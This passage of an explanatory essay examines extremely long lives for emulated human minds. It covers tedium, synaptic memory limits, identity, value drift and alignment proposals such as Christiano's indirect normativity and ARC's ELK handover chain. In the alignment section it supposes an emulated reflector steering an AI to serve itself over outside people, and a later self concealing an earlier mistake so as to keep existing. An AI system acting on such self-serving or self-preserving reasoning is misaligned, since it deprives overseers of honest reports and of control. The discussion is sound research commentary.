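An ordinary expected-value calculation can't compare these options, because adding a chance of infinite good to a chance of infinite bad gives no defined answer. Gorman therefore recommends great caution.

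The expected value of a longer life can be calculated if that life is limited. Suppose that an 80-year-old could live to 300, that each interesting year is worth +1 and each tedious year −1, and that there is a 50% chance of permanent tedium from the age of 150 (all these numbers are invented). Without tedium, the extra 220 years are worth +220. With tedium, the person gets 70 good years and 150 bad ones, worth −80 in total. The expected value is +70, so the longer life is worth choosing unless the chance of tedium is above 73%.

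The bet improves if the person can leave. If they could stop after ten tedious years, the bad outcome would be worth +60 instead of −80, and the average would rise to +140. Elina could leave because her elixir wore off after 300 years. An emulation could leave only if its operators agreed to stop or pause it when asked. The risk of having no way out is a much stronger reason for caution than the length of the life.

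### Three hundred years, or a thousand

Behrendt and several other philosophers read Williams as a critic of long life in general, not just of immortality. On that reading, the age at which tedium would begin matters a great deal. Steven Austad, a biologist who studies aging, has calculated that people who never aged or fell ill would live for 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. If the risk stayed constant, about 95% of them would survive for 300 years and 84% for 1,000. If tedium began at Elina's age, few people would have a fatal accident early enough to avoid it.

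Williams gave no reason to expect tedium within a few hundred years. His argument needs only a finite number of interests that each last a finite time, and the total could be 250 years or 250,000. Even if everyone would eventually run out of interests in an endless life, it wouldn't follow that anyone would do so in the first thousand years. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin consider total exhaustion at least an interesting possibility over many millennia, but they think 300 years is too short for it to be inevitable.

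The claim that every interest runs out also matters less over 300 years, because a few interests that each lasted a century would fill the time, as would a larger number of shorter ones. A person wouldn't need to change character suddenly to find new interests. Williams allowed that a distant future could become attractive to someone who could see the series of changes leading to it, and over three centuries those changes could be as gradual as the ones people already go through.

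The only remaining evidence for an early date is Elina, who is fictional. Even within the story, her age isn't the only possible cause of her misery. She lived under a series of false names and outlived the people she loved, while everyone around her expected an ordinary lifespan. Someone who had lived that way for 60 years might be cold and joyless too. An emulation with long-lived friends, nothing to hide and a free choice of work would be in a very different position.

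## Limited memory and remaining the same person

Donald Bruckner replied to Williams that people forget, so old pursuits can become new again. A faithful emulation of a human brain could hardly avoid forgetting, because it would have to fit centuries of experience into the same hundred trillion or so synapses. If it forgot enough to enjoy chess as a beginner again, it might also forget the people and promises that connected it to the person whose brain was scanned.

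### How new memories overwrite old ones

The brain stores memories largely by changing the strengths of its synapses, and many memories share the same synapses. The best-known model of this is the Hopfield network, in which every neuron connects to every other. Storing a memory strengthens the links between neurons in the same state and weakens the links between neurons in different states. When the network receives part of the memory, it fills in the rest.

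Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, explain that such a network can hold about 0.138 memories per neuron, or 138 memories for 1,000 neurons. If it stores more, it can no longer recall any of them. It avoids this collapse only if old memories fade fast enough to make room for new ones.

Synapses that can take only a few strengths make the problem worse. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) describes an attempt around 1990 to build this kind of network on an electronic chip. The chip could store practically nothing because each new memory quickly overwrote the earlier ones, not because the synapses were unstable over time.

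Suppose that each of N synapses is either strong or weak, and that every new memory resets a tenth of them (an invented figure). After t more memories, the trace of an old one has shrunk to 0.9^t of its original size. It still stands out from the random variation that the other memories cause as long as:

0.1 × √N × 0.9^t > 1

*Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017) reports that a network's memory capacity grows only with the logarithm of its size. A memory survives about 44 newer ones in a network with a million synapses, and about 66 in one with 100 million. People remember far more than this, so real synapses must work differently from the modelled ones.

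Real synapses are certainly more complicated than the simplest models of them. *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015) proposes a model in which each synapse contains several linked processes, some fast and some slow, and memories last for a time that grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, also found that limiting synapses to a few strengths need not reduce storage, provided each neuron has few enough synapses. If designers of an emulation saved computing power by simplifying what happens inside a synapse, the emulation might seem normal on its first day but lose most of its memories of the past within a few years.

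People also change memories by recalling them. In experiments first published in 1920, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people in Cambridge read a Native American folk tale and retell it several times. They dropped unfamiliar details and made the story more like the ones they knew. If someone recalled an event once a year and each recall preserved 98% of the accurate detail (again, an invented figure), 36% would be left after 50 years and 0.2% after 300. The person might feel just as sure of the story. An emulation's operators could at least check the memory by starting a fresh copy of the original scan and asking it what happened.

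### How much a brain could hold

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 how much people retain. Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and then took a test minutes to days later. He estimated how much they had learned by comparing their scores with those of people who had not studied the material. For every type of material, people retained about two bits per second of study, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

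*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that Landauer's various estimates of lifetime memory all came to roughly a billion bits, and mentions a detailed critique of them. Merkle considers the figure accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

Counting synapses gives a much higher upper limit on memory. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) examined tissue from the rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories. They compared pairs of synapses that one nerve fibre had made on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals, so a difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The pairs were nearly identical,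 with a typical variation of about 8%, while sizes across the tissue varied 60-fold. At that precision, the range allows about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how much a person can take in over a lifetime. Even someone who memorised day and night for 100 years, as fast as a champion memoriser of playing cards, would acquire only about 30 billion bits.

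| What the estimate covers | Bits |
|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 12.5 million |
| Everything a person retains in a lifetime (Landauer) | about 1 billion |
| The most a person could take in over 100 years (Zheng and Meister) | about 30 billion |
| 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each | 470 trillion |

Dividing the synapse ceiling by Landauer's figure gives 470,000 lifetimes. At 70 years per lifetime, a brain would take about 33 million years to fill up, so 300 years of memories would fit easily.

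That conclusion is far too optimistic, though the number of bits per synapse is not the main reason. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same rat tissue by another method and found 4.1 to 4.6 bits. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only 2 bits in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. Assuming 2 bits everywhere would still give 14 million years.

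A bigger problem is that counting synaptic strengths measures what an outside observer could read from the synapses. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that a brain, unlike that observer, has to retrieve its memories through its own neurons. A Hopfield network with 1,000 neurons, for example, can recall 138 memories of 1,000 bits each, spread over about 500,000 connections, which is less than 0.3 bits per connection. Each connection can take 139 different values, so counting values would suggest about 7 bits per connection, some 25 times too many. Zheng and Meister add that the synapse count includes combinations of strengths that would not make a working brain. Synapses also have to support seeing, walking and talking, as well as memory.

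Ordinary forgetting is the clearest evidence that memory loss doesn't depend only on spare capacity. If it did, a 70-year-old would have used about 0.0002% of their capacity and would have no need to forget anything. Yet people forget most of what happens to them. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) reports that memory theorists usually attribute forgetting to failed retrieval, changed surroundings and interference from other memories. All three can occur even when memory is nearly empty.

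The theories of synapses don't settle how long memories could last either. Suppose a brain forms one lasting memory per waking minute. In an older model of complex synapses, the number of newer memories that a memory can survive is roughly the square root of the number of synapses. For 100 trillion synapses, that is 10 million memories, or about 29 years. If a memory could instead survive as many newer ones as there are synapses, it would last about 285 million years. These estimates ignore constants that nobody knows for a human brain, but they show how little we can infer from the theories about memory over 300 years.

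### What people still know after 50 years

Since Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments with nonsense syllables in 1885, researchers have found that forgetting is fast at first and then levels off. *100 Years of Forgetting* (Rubin and Wenzel, 1996) describes this pattern. The levelling off could greatly affect how much a person remembers after centuries.

In a 1975 study, the psychologist Harry Bahrick and his colleagues tested people's memory of their high-school classmates at different times after graduation. People recognised about 90% of names and faces for the first 15 years. Their recognition of names then fell markedly, while their recognition of faces began to decline only after about 35 years. These results are less impressive than the account in *Visual memory*, which reports that people could still recognise almost all of the faces after 50 years.

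In 1984, Bahrick published a study of 733 people who had learned Spanish at school or college up to 50 years earlier. They had forgotten much of it in the first three to six years, then very little for about another 25. Bahrick called the knowledge that remained stable "permastore". People who had originally learned more Spanish kept more of it, and AFT's *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?* describes the same pattern for school learning in general. *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, a survey of retention studies, found that studies covering the longest periods were the most likely to show no further forgetting, although researchers may choose especially durable material for such studies.

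Knowledge of Spanish declined again towards the end of the 50 years. Most of the participants were old by then, so the cause may have been brain aging, which an emulation could avoid. In that case, an emulation might keep its school Spanish for centuries. But the participants had only 50 years of other experience to interfere with their Spanish. An emulation that went on to learn Portuguese, Italian and Catalan could face much more interference.

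Recognition also requires little information. *Visual memory* describes an experiment in which people looked at 10,000 pictures over three days and could still pick out more than 90% of them a week later. Landauer's method puts the information needed at 10 to 14 bits per picture, so all 10,000 would take at most 140,000 bits, or about 0.01% of a billion bits. These figures cover only recognition, and remembering a friendship involves much more than finding a face familiar.

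People remember some periods of their lives much better than others. When researchers give older people a word such as "river" and ask for a memory it brings to mind, people recall almost nothing from before the age of three, many events from recent years, and unusually many from between the ages of about 10 and 30. Psychologists call the last group the reminiscence bump. The bump might exist because young brains store memories better, or because so much happens for the first time at that age. In a small study in 1998, Robert Schrauf and David Rubin found that people who had emigrated in their mid-thirties had a bump around the time of the move, which supports the second explanation. If that explanation is right, every new start in a 300-year life could produce its own cluster of memories, with the emulation's original youth as one of many.

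### Methuselah and overlapping links

In "Survival and Identity" (1976), the philosopher David Lewis asked what fading memory would mean for someone as old as the biblical Methuselah. Lewis thought of a person as a series of stages, each covering a short stretch of life. Stages belong to the same person if the later ones inherit enough of the earlier ones' memories, beliefs, desires and character. He supposed, for illustration, that these connections disappear over 137 years. No single person could then last longer than that, even though Methuselah's body lived for 969 years.

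Suppose the same limit applied to an emulation that lives for 300 years after the scan. One person would last from year 0 to year 137 and another from year 50 to year 187, with others starting at every moment in between. The emulation in year 100 would be a stage of all these people. In year 300, it would be the same person as in year 163 but not the same person as on its first day. If it were bored by then, the bored person would not be the one who had chosen a long life, which would make Williams's argument rather different.

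*Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) explains that Lewis accepted these overlapping people but tried to make them seem less strange by counting stages, which gives only one at a time. The usual psychological theory of identity avoids the overlap because it doesn't require direct connections. Adults remember nothing of being one year old, but few conclude that they were a different person then.

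Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes connectedness from continuity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an event or carrying out an earlier intention. It is strong if there are at least half as many links as there are from one day to the next in an ordinary life. Continuity means a chain of overlapping periods of strong connectedness.

If the number of direct links halved every 40 years (an invented rate), a 300-year-old emulation would be continuous with its first day but barely connected to it:

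| Years since the scan | Direct links left | Steps in the chain back to the scan |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 1 |
| 80 | 25% | 2 |
| 120 | 13% | 3 |
| 200 | 3% | 5 |
| 300 | 0.6% | 8 |

Lewis allowed that two stages can belong to the same person to a greater or lesser degree. Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, objected that identity can't be the same thing as the connections between stages, because identity is all or nothing and the connections come in degrees. He concluded that we should care about connectedness and continuity themselves, and that identity matters only because it usually accompanies them.

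This is a more useful way to think about a very long life, because nobody has to find the year in which one person ended. Someone deciding whether to be scanned can look forward to all 300 years if they care mainly about continuity. But if they care mainly about connectedness, the result is uncomfortable, because they have little more reason to care about the person living the last century than about a distant descendant. A new copy started from the old scan would be much more closely connected to them.

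### Fresh experience or a connected life

Slower forgetting would keep the emulation closer to the person who was scanned, but it would also leave less for it to rediscover. Suppose that memories of a finished hobby and links to the past fade at the same rate:

| Memories halve every | Hobby forgotten after 50 years away | Links to the first day left after 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 58% | 0.6% |
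| 100 years | 29% | 13% |
| 400 years | 8% | 59% |

If the emulation forgot at the fastest rate, it could take up chess again with more than half of the game to relearn, but it would have almost no direct connection to its original. At the slowest rate, it would still be recognisably connected to its original after 300 years, but it would find chess nearly as stale as when it quit.

The choice is less stark if different things fade at different rates. Somebody who forgets the plots of detective novels can enjoy them again and loses very little of themselves, but somebody who forgets a marriage loses much more. People already protect the memories they care about by talking about them, keeping photographs and seeing old friends, and an emulation could do the same, even if each retelling made the memories a little less accurate.

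Operators might try to preserve old memories by making important synapses harder to change. Zenke and Laborieux describe artificial networks that do this to keep old skills while learning new ones. Protecting too many synapses would leave too few for new memories, which is a different problem from the loss of plasticity in unprotected networks. Someone would also have to decide which memories matter, and nobody yet knows how to find them in a human brain.

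### Values without the memories behind them

An emulation could forget nearly every event of its first century and still care about the same things. People with brain injuries can know what they are like without remembering how they found out. After a motorcycle accident in 1981, Kent Cochrane, a Canadian known to researchers as K.C., could not recall a single event from his life. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him to rate his own personality, his ratings broadly agreed with his mother's ratings of him. The accident had changed his personality and his ratings matched the new one, so he must have learned what he was now like without remembering any of the events he learned it from.

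Repetition may explain how values can last when memory is limited. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* describes CJ, who had had amnesia since childhood and needed far more practice than his younger sister to learn 12 abbreviations. In tests over the next nine weeks, he recalled all of them, while her score fell to 92%. After longer delays he still knew 10, and later 9. Values could plausibly form in a similar way, through thousands of small choices, but the study did not test this.

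Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols provide the closest evidence in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015). They asked 248 family members of people with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, which mainly affects movement) how the patients had changed and whether they still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, had the greatest effect on whether patients seemed like the same person, while memory loss had no measurable effect. Frontotemporal dementia, which often changes how people treat others while leaving memory fairly intact, disrupted perceived identity more than Alzheimer's did.

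These answers measure how patients seemed to their families, who might overlook changes that the patient would have minded. Still, the contrast between the diseases suggests that moral character and memory for events can fail separately. Many people with Alzheimer's remain kind even after forgetting the people they were kind to, while some people with frontotemporal dementia stop caring about family members they still remember.

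Alzheimer's can spare someone's character for a time because it damages some parts of the brain earlier than others. This is less reassuring about an emulation's values over 300 years, because overwriting could affect any synapse that keeps learning, including those that support values. Values would probably last longest if the emulation kept acting on them. An emulation that has to be honest with colleagues every day would keep practising honesty, but its concern for wild animals could fade like unused Spanish if it never encountered any.

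Even if a value survives, a person may be easier to argue out of it once they have forgotten how they came to hold it. A doctor who became careful about checking doses after a patient died might stay careful for a century after forgetting the patient. But if a colleague then proposed dropping the checks to save time, the doctor would no longer remember the best reason to refuse.

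## When a change of values is a loss and when it is an improvement

A doctor who stopped checking doses after forgetting why the checks mattered would be making a mistake. But if new equipment had made dosing errors impossible, continuing the checks for another century would waste time. Panel studies can measure how much people's values change, but not whether the change is a loss or an improvement.

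Keeping the same values can be a failure too. Imagine someone had scanned a kind English merchant in 1750 who saw nothing wrong with the slave trade. If his values were perfectly stable, he would still see nothing wrong with it 300 years later.

Death has limited this problem so far because, as Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes, new generations replace the people who hold entrenched values. The paper argues that if Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, his regime could have lasted indefinitely, barring outside interference.

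### One person over 200 years

Suppose that Ruth, an emulation, starts out giving a tenth of her income to strangers in distant countries. Over 200 subjective years, her concern for strangers could shrink or grow in several ways:

| | Ruth comes to care less | Ruth comes to care more |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | A philosopher convinces her that people owe help only to those they have a relationship with | A philosopher convinces her that distance makes no difference to what people deserve |
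| Habit | She deals only with a few colleagues and gradually stops thinking about anyone else | She answers a helpline every week and grows attached to the callers |
| Social pressure | Her friends mock people who worry about outsiders, and she comes to agree | Her friends admire generosity, and she comes to share their attitude |

Any of these changes is value drift if Ruth would not endorse it on careful reflection, and growth if she would. Her values are locked in if they have become very unlikely to change, however good the reasons for changing them. An emulation might lock in its values by editing its own software. It could also adopt a value that includes a wish to keep that value, such as wanting to obey a particular religious teacher and to go on wanting to obey. Lock-in would protect Ruth from drift but also prevent growth.

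Some apparent changes of value are corrections of factual beliefs. If Ruth stopped giving because she found out that the charity was stealing the money, she would still care about strangers as much as before. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the similar example of a man who stops caring about his puppy's happiness when he learns that the puppy is an unconscious robot.

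When someone's values really change, it is hard to decide whose reflection should count in judging the change and what that reflection should involve. People who believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks can call a change an improvement if it brings someone closer to those facts, but they still need a way to recognise when it does. Carlsmith considers the view that there are no such facts, and that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would want. On that view, the choice of how to reflect matters even more, because there is nothing outside the reflection to check its result against.

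### Asking the earlier self

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

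Someone who receives a promise can normally release the other person from it. We make exceptions when something clouds their judgment, as when a smoker trying to quit begs for a cigarette. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that his wife might still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man, and the husband now asking her to break it is only that man's later self.

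Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning undermines the original arrangement. If the older man is too separate from his younger self to release his wife from her promise, the younger man had no right to give away the older man's land. The wife has presumably also changed over those 20 years, so her younger self's promise might no longer bind her.

Letting the earlier self decide also raises a moral problem. The merchant of 1750 could have used the same kind of document to keep his money in the slave trade even if he later came to believe slavery was wrong. The Russian's plan seems admirable mainly to people who share his ideals.

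An earlier self may also know too little to judge a change of values. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have had it, and if it changes what they care about. Paul's example in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) is an offer to become a vampire. Having a first child can be a real case, because a childless person comparing life with and without children can't yet know what parenthood would be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes critics who reply that bringing up a much younger sibling, for example, gives people a fair idea of parenthood. Such preparation would be harder to find for a third century of life.

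Many transformations also happen gradually, as *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues, so there may be no single moment at which to ask the earlier self. Asking every year wouldn't solve this, because if Ruth's concern for strangers fell by 1% a year, she might accept each small change and still have only 13% of it left after 200 years.

### Asking the later self

In Paul's example, everyone who has become a vampire recommends it. Their recommendation is poor evidence, because the bite may have changed what they want. Carlsmith makes the same point about brainwashing. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips could easily believe that they had come to see the truth. Ruth's approval of her new indifference would also be poor evidence if her friends had mocked her into it.

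The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. Suppose Ruth can lock in her values at the start of a 200-year life, and her self in each year rates the whole life from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented). If she locks them in, every self sees its values respected throughout and gives the life an 8. If she doesn't, and her values change halfway through, every self dislikes about half of the life and gives it a 5. With equal weights, the locked-in life therefore scores higher. But the merchant's selves could give the same scores, so refusing to learn can raise a life's score by keeping its selves in agreement.

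According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul instead objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like other people whose preferences need adding up, although the person is supposed to be choosing their own future.

### Asking both selves with full information

A stricter test is whether Ruth's earlier and later selves would both approve of the change if they knew all the relevant facts. Changes that depend on false beliefs about strangers would fail this test, as would some that people accept only because they don't know the cause. If Ruth learned that she had adopted her friends' contempt only to fit in, she might reject it.

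Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns it would do this to them may not want to read it. But full information seems to include having read the novel, in which case both the earlier and the later self would be egoists and would approve of the change. The test therefore can't show whether the novel gave the reader an insight or corrupted them.

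A mind that knew everything relevant might be too strange to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It can't explain why in terms he understands. It may have discovered something precious or may no longer share his values at all.

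Facts may not settle conflicts between values either. Two versions of Ruth could know everything about the same friends and strangers and still disagree about how much to sacrifice for each.

### Judging how the change happened

If neither self is a reliable judge, we could look at the process that changed the values instead. Carlsmith discusses the idea that we should distrust an influence that would have worked whatever its message. Mockery fails this test, because Ruth's friends could have mocked her into almost any opinion. Growing up somewhere also fails, because people come to love whichever town and family they have, yet few of us would call that brainwashing. The egoist novel passes, because it works only through its content.

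Careful reasoning does not guarantee good values. Someone who wanted other people to suffer could reason consistently, correct every factual mistake and still want them to suffer.

The philosopher Agnes Callard describes how people work to change their own values. She calls this aspiration and defines it as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new (quoted in Katsafanas, 2019, *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*). For example, two students take a music class. Both want a good grade, but only one also wants to learn to love music, though she can't yet explain what is valuable about it. She may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. Callard says she acts on a "proleptic" reason, which appeals partly to what she cares about now and partly to what she hopes to care about later.

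This partly answers Paul, because people don't have to choose a new life all at once. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason explains that prospective parents imagine having children, learn about parenthood and spend time with other people's children. Ruth might similarly volunteer for the helpline because she suspects she should care more about strangers, even though she doesn't yet know what caring more would be like.

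Katsafanas doubts that aspiration requires a special kind of reason. He used to hate running but liked being outdoors and facing a challenge, so he kept running until he loved it for its own sake. Ordinary reasons explained what he did at every stage. Even if he is right, Callard has identified an important difference between Ruth's possible histories. In one, Ruth worked towards caring about the callers, while in the other she merely gave in to her friends' mockery.

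But people can also work at becoming worse. A recruit to a violent gang might train himself to feel no pity. Callard would deny that this is aspiration, because she thinks people can aspire only to something good. So we would need to know whether caring more about strangers is good before we could apply her test to Ruth.

These tests are more useful as warnings than as definitions. Ruth's drift into indifference through habit should worry her operators, because her earlier self would have objected to it, she never chose it, and she may be unable to give a reason for it. A change through argument is much harder to judge. If she had thought for years about the philosopher's case against helping strangers and been persuaded, we could hardly call the change a loss without saying where the argument goes wrong.

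### When the order of arguments matters

Path dependence means that where someone ends up depends on the route they took. Much of ordinary life is like this. For example, a person might fall in love with a medical student who reads the Stoics, move to another state with her and end up with different friends and opinions. Even someone who thinks carefully for 200 years might reach different conclusions depending on which books they read first.

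Suppose Ruth's concern for strangers starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. One argument supports a concern of 9, and another supports 1. Ruth takes an argument seriously only if its conclusion is within 4 points of her present view, and each time she does, she moves halfway towards that conclusion. This rule and its numbers are invented.

| | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument | After hearing both many times |
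|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears the argument for 9 first | 5 | 7 | 7 | almost 9 |
| Hears the argument for 1 first | 5 | 3 | 3 | almost 1 |

Both versions of Ruth have heard the same arguments equally often. Each thinks the argument she rejects is absurd and approves of how she reached her view. More time would only move them further apart. If Ruth had waited until she had heard both arguments and then weighted them equally, she would have stayed at 5 whichever she heard first. But that is also a choice about how to reflect, and another person might reasonably weigh the arguments differently.

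Carlsmith thinks idealised versions of a person might still converge on similar values by different routes, and that even if they didn't, they would probably agree on some things. Few of them, for instance, would devote themselves to eating bricks. If a person would reach the same conclusion in almost whatever order they read things, that is some evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on an accident. It doesn't prove that the conclusion is good, because some bad ideas might persuade nearly everyone who encounters them.

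### Removing boredom to preserve a mind

Removing an emulation's capacity for boredom may be a large change of values, even if its operators do it to keep the emulation content and its values stable for centuries. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities. We don't mind repeating some things, such as breathing, but we would get tired of playing one level of a video game forever, even if the colours changed slightly each time.

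Yudkowsky argues that boredom evolved because it made people explore, and that people now value novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex even when they use contraception. Suppose that the best experience anyone has found rates 10 out of 10, while a varied life averages 7. A mind that never got bored and cared only about how good each moment was should replay the 10 forever. Yudkowsky imagines an alien civilisation replaying its most exciting video game forever. Most people would see that as a terrible waste, even if the aliens enjoyed every minute.

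The opposing view is that boredom is just a useful mechanism. In the opportunity-cost model, for example, boredom is a signal that another activity would serve a person better. On this view, someone who had found the best possible activity would lose nothing if boredom were removed. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay doubt that most people value novelty as he does. One points out that people can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still have fun. Another sees no reason to refuse endless pleasure after meeting one's obligations to others.

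Yudkowsky accepts that any intelligent agent has to explore, but argues that this isn't enough to produce human boredom. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would look for better methods until further searching no longer helped, then use the best one over and over.

The two views therefore make different predictions when there is nothing better left to find. Someone who values variety itself would still refuse to replay the best experience forever, while someone who values boredom only as a way to find better experiences would accept. Most people would probably refuse, which favours Yudkowsky's view, although some might refuse only because they weren't convinced that the experience was the best.

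It might be possible to remove the unpleasant feeling of boredom and keep the preference for variety, though nobody knows whether the two can be separated in a human brain. An emulation changed in this way could move on from a game it had mastered without first becoming miserable. Operators would at least need to ask the emulation before making the change, because its approval afterwards would mean very little.

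## AI alignment plans that run emulated humans for long periods

AI alignment means getting AI systems to pursue goals that people would endorse. It is difficult partly because nobody can write down everything people care about. An emulated person already has human values, so some researchers hope that an AI could take its goals from an emulation, or that a team of emulations could do the alignment research. Several of these plans involve running an emulated person for longer than anyone has lived, and their success depends on whether that person stays sane and keeps good values.

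### A person, a terminal and unlimited time

Indirect normativity means specifying an AI's goals by reference to what people would conclude after idealized reflection, instead of listing the goals. The term comes from Nick Bostrom. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano turned the idea into a mathematical definition. He believed it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

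The definition works like this:

1. Researchers record data about one person's brain. They define the person as the mathematical model that best explains the data, which a computer could find in principle by searching through every possible model.
2. They define a virtual environment in which this person can use a computer with unlimited power.
3. The person thinks for as long as they like. They can build themselves a pleasant place to live, create companions and simulate whole worlds like Earth.
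4. The person settles on a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and uses it to produce a single number. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

Nobody has to run the simulation, because an AI could reason about its result instead. We can know that the product of a million odd numbers is odd without multiplying them, and an AI could similarly work out that the person would give a low score to a world in which it tortured people. Early critics doubted that an AI could infer even that from raw brain data. Christiano replied that it could learn about people by watching them or asking them questions. The critics' objection is much weaker now than in 2012, because AI systems learn a great deal about people from text before anyone gives them a goal.

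Doubts remain about whether the emulated person would stay sane. One critic compared the plan to kidnapping someone, putting them in a box and telling them to spend the rest of their life on a moral question. The critic said the prisoner might become mentally ill after the first ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano answered that the person would probably start by making themselves comfortable and creating a community to work with. Another critic thought this asked too much of one person, who would have to create other people, organise a society and keep their own values from drifting before anyone could help. Someone with unlimited computing power could also create an endless supply of entertainment and never get round to the question.

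Christiano accepted that values might change in other ways. For example, the person would soon realise that they existed only in a hypothetical situation, and might start to care more about hypothetical people. The person could even decide that the AI should serve them and their simulated friends instead of the people outside.

These plans assume that someone with enough time to think will arrive at better values. The most relevant psychological finding is that scores on the Berlin wisdom test stop rising at about age 25. Studies of professional ethicists offer little more support for the assumption.

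### Handing over to tomorrow's self

Christiano and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described a version with much shorter steps in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). Most of the report is about getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers. If researchers solved that problem, a person could ask the AI about possible versions of themselves 24 hours from now and choose the one they would most trust to make decisions.

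Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock a door. It predicts that the person will be safe and well fed tomorrow if it locks the door, and will miss a meal if it doesn't. The person prefers to hand over to their well-fed future self, who then chooses among their own possible successors, and so on. After very many steps, the last person in the chain has learned enough to judge the long-term consequences of what the AI does today.

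The AI can't predict in any detail what that last person will think, but it only has to predict that they will want to be alive, free and able to act on their conclusions. It would keep people safe, gather resources for them and wait until they decide how to use those resources. According to a reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, this kind of alignment is not meant to replace people's own decisions about how to reflect and what to value.

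The people in the chain would live ordinary lives in the real world, with an AI protecting them. Christiano preferred this to his earlier version partly because hypothetical people in a very strange situation might reach bad conclusions. The new plan still assumes that people are basically reasonable, that an AI can keep them safe and fairly happy while it competes for resources, and that they are willing to wait for answers.

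Three hundred years would contain about 110,000 daily handovers. As with Ruth's slow loss of concern for strangers, each change could be too small to notice while the total became very large. *Eliciting latent knowledge* recognises that small errors could send the process off course, and replies that people already take this risk whenever they trust their future selves. That is true, but so far people have taken it only over decades.

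The report has a more inventive answer to deliberate manipulation. In its example, a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advertisement that makes a viewer devote their life to making paperclips five years later. The viewer can't tell that anything went wrong, but nearly all the versions of them who saw a different advertisement that day would think such a life was a waste. The AI could therefore give little weight to the one version who disagrees.

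This method catches only unusual influences. If habit or forgetting gradually made almost every version of a person lose interest in strangers, the average would shift too, and the AI would treat the loss as the person's considered opinion.

Christiano also saw a problem with asking later selves whether things had gone well. A person in the chain who realised an earlier step had been a mistake might keep quiet, because correcting it would mean a different person existed in their place. He had no clear solution.

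The 2021 plan depends above all on how well people notice slow changes in themselves. Studies of the "end of history illusion" suggest that people expect to change less than they do, although part of that gap may come from faulty memories.

### Running researchers faster

Other plans would use emulations as workers. In 2023, David Dalrymple, known as davidad, gave a ten-minute talk on a plan that he thought might produce human uploads (emulations made by scanning a brain) before 2040 with unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is a discussion of the plan between Dalrymple, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the organiser. The plan's appeal is that it would run alignment researchers faster, without having to make them cleverer or slow AI down.

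Dalrymple thinks a scan has to show which proteins are in each neuron's membranes, as well as how the neurons connect. He was about 70% confident that these proteins would be an obstacle. One way to see them is to soak slices of brain in a gel that swells to 11 times its original size in each direction, then photograph them with microscopes. The brain's 1,400 cubic centimetres would become about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope would take about six million years to photograph that much, so finishing in ten years would take roughly 600,000 microscopes and cost about $120 billion.

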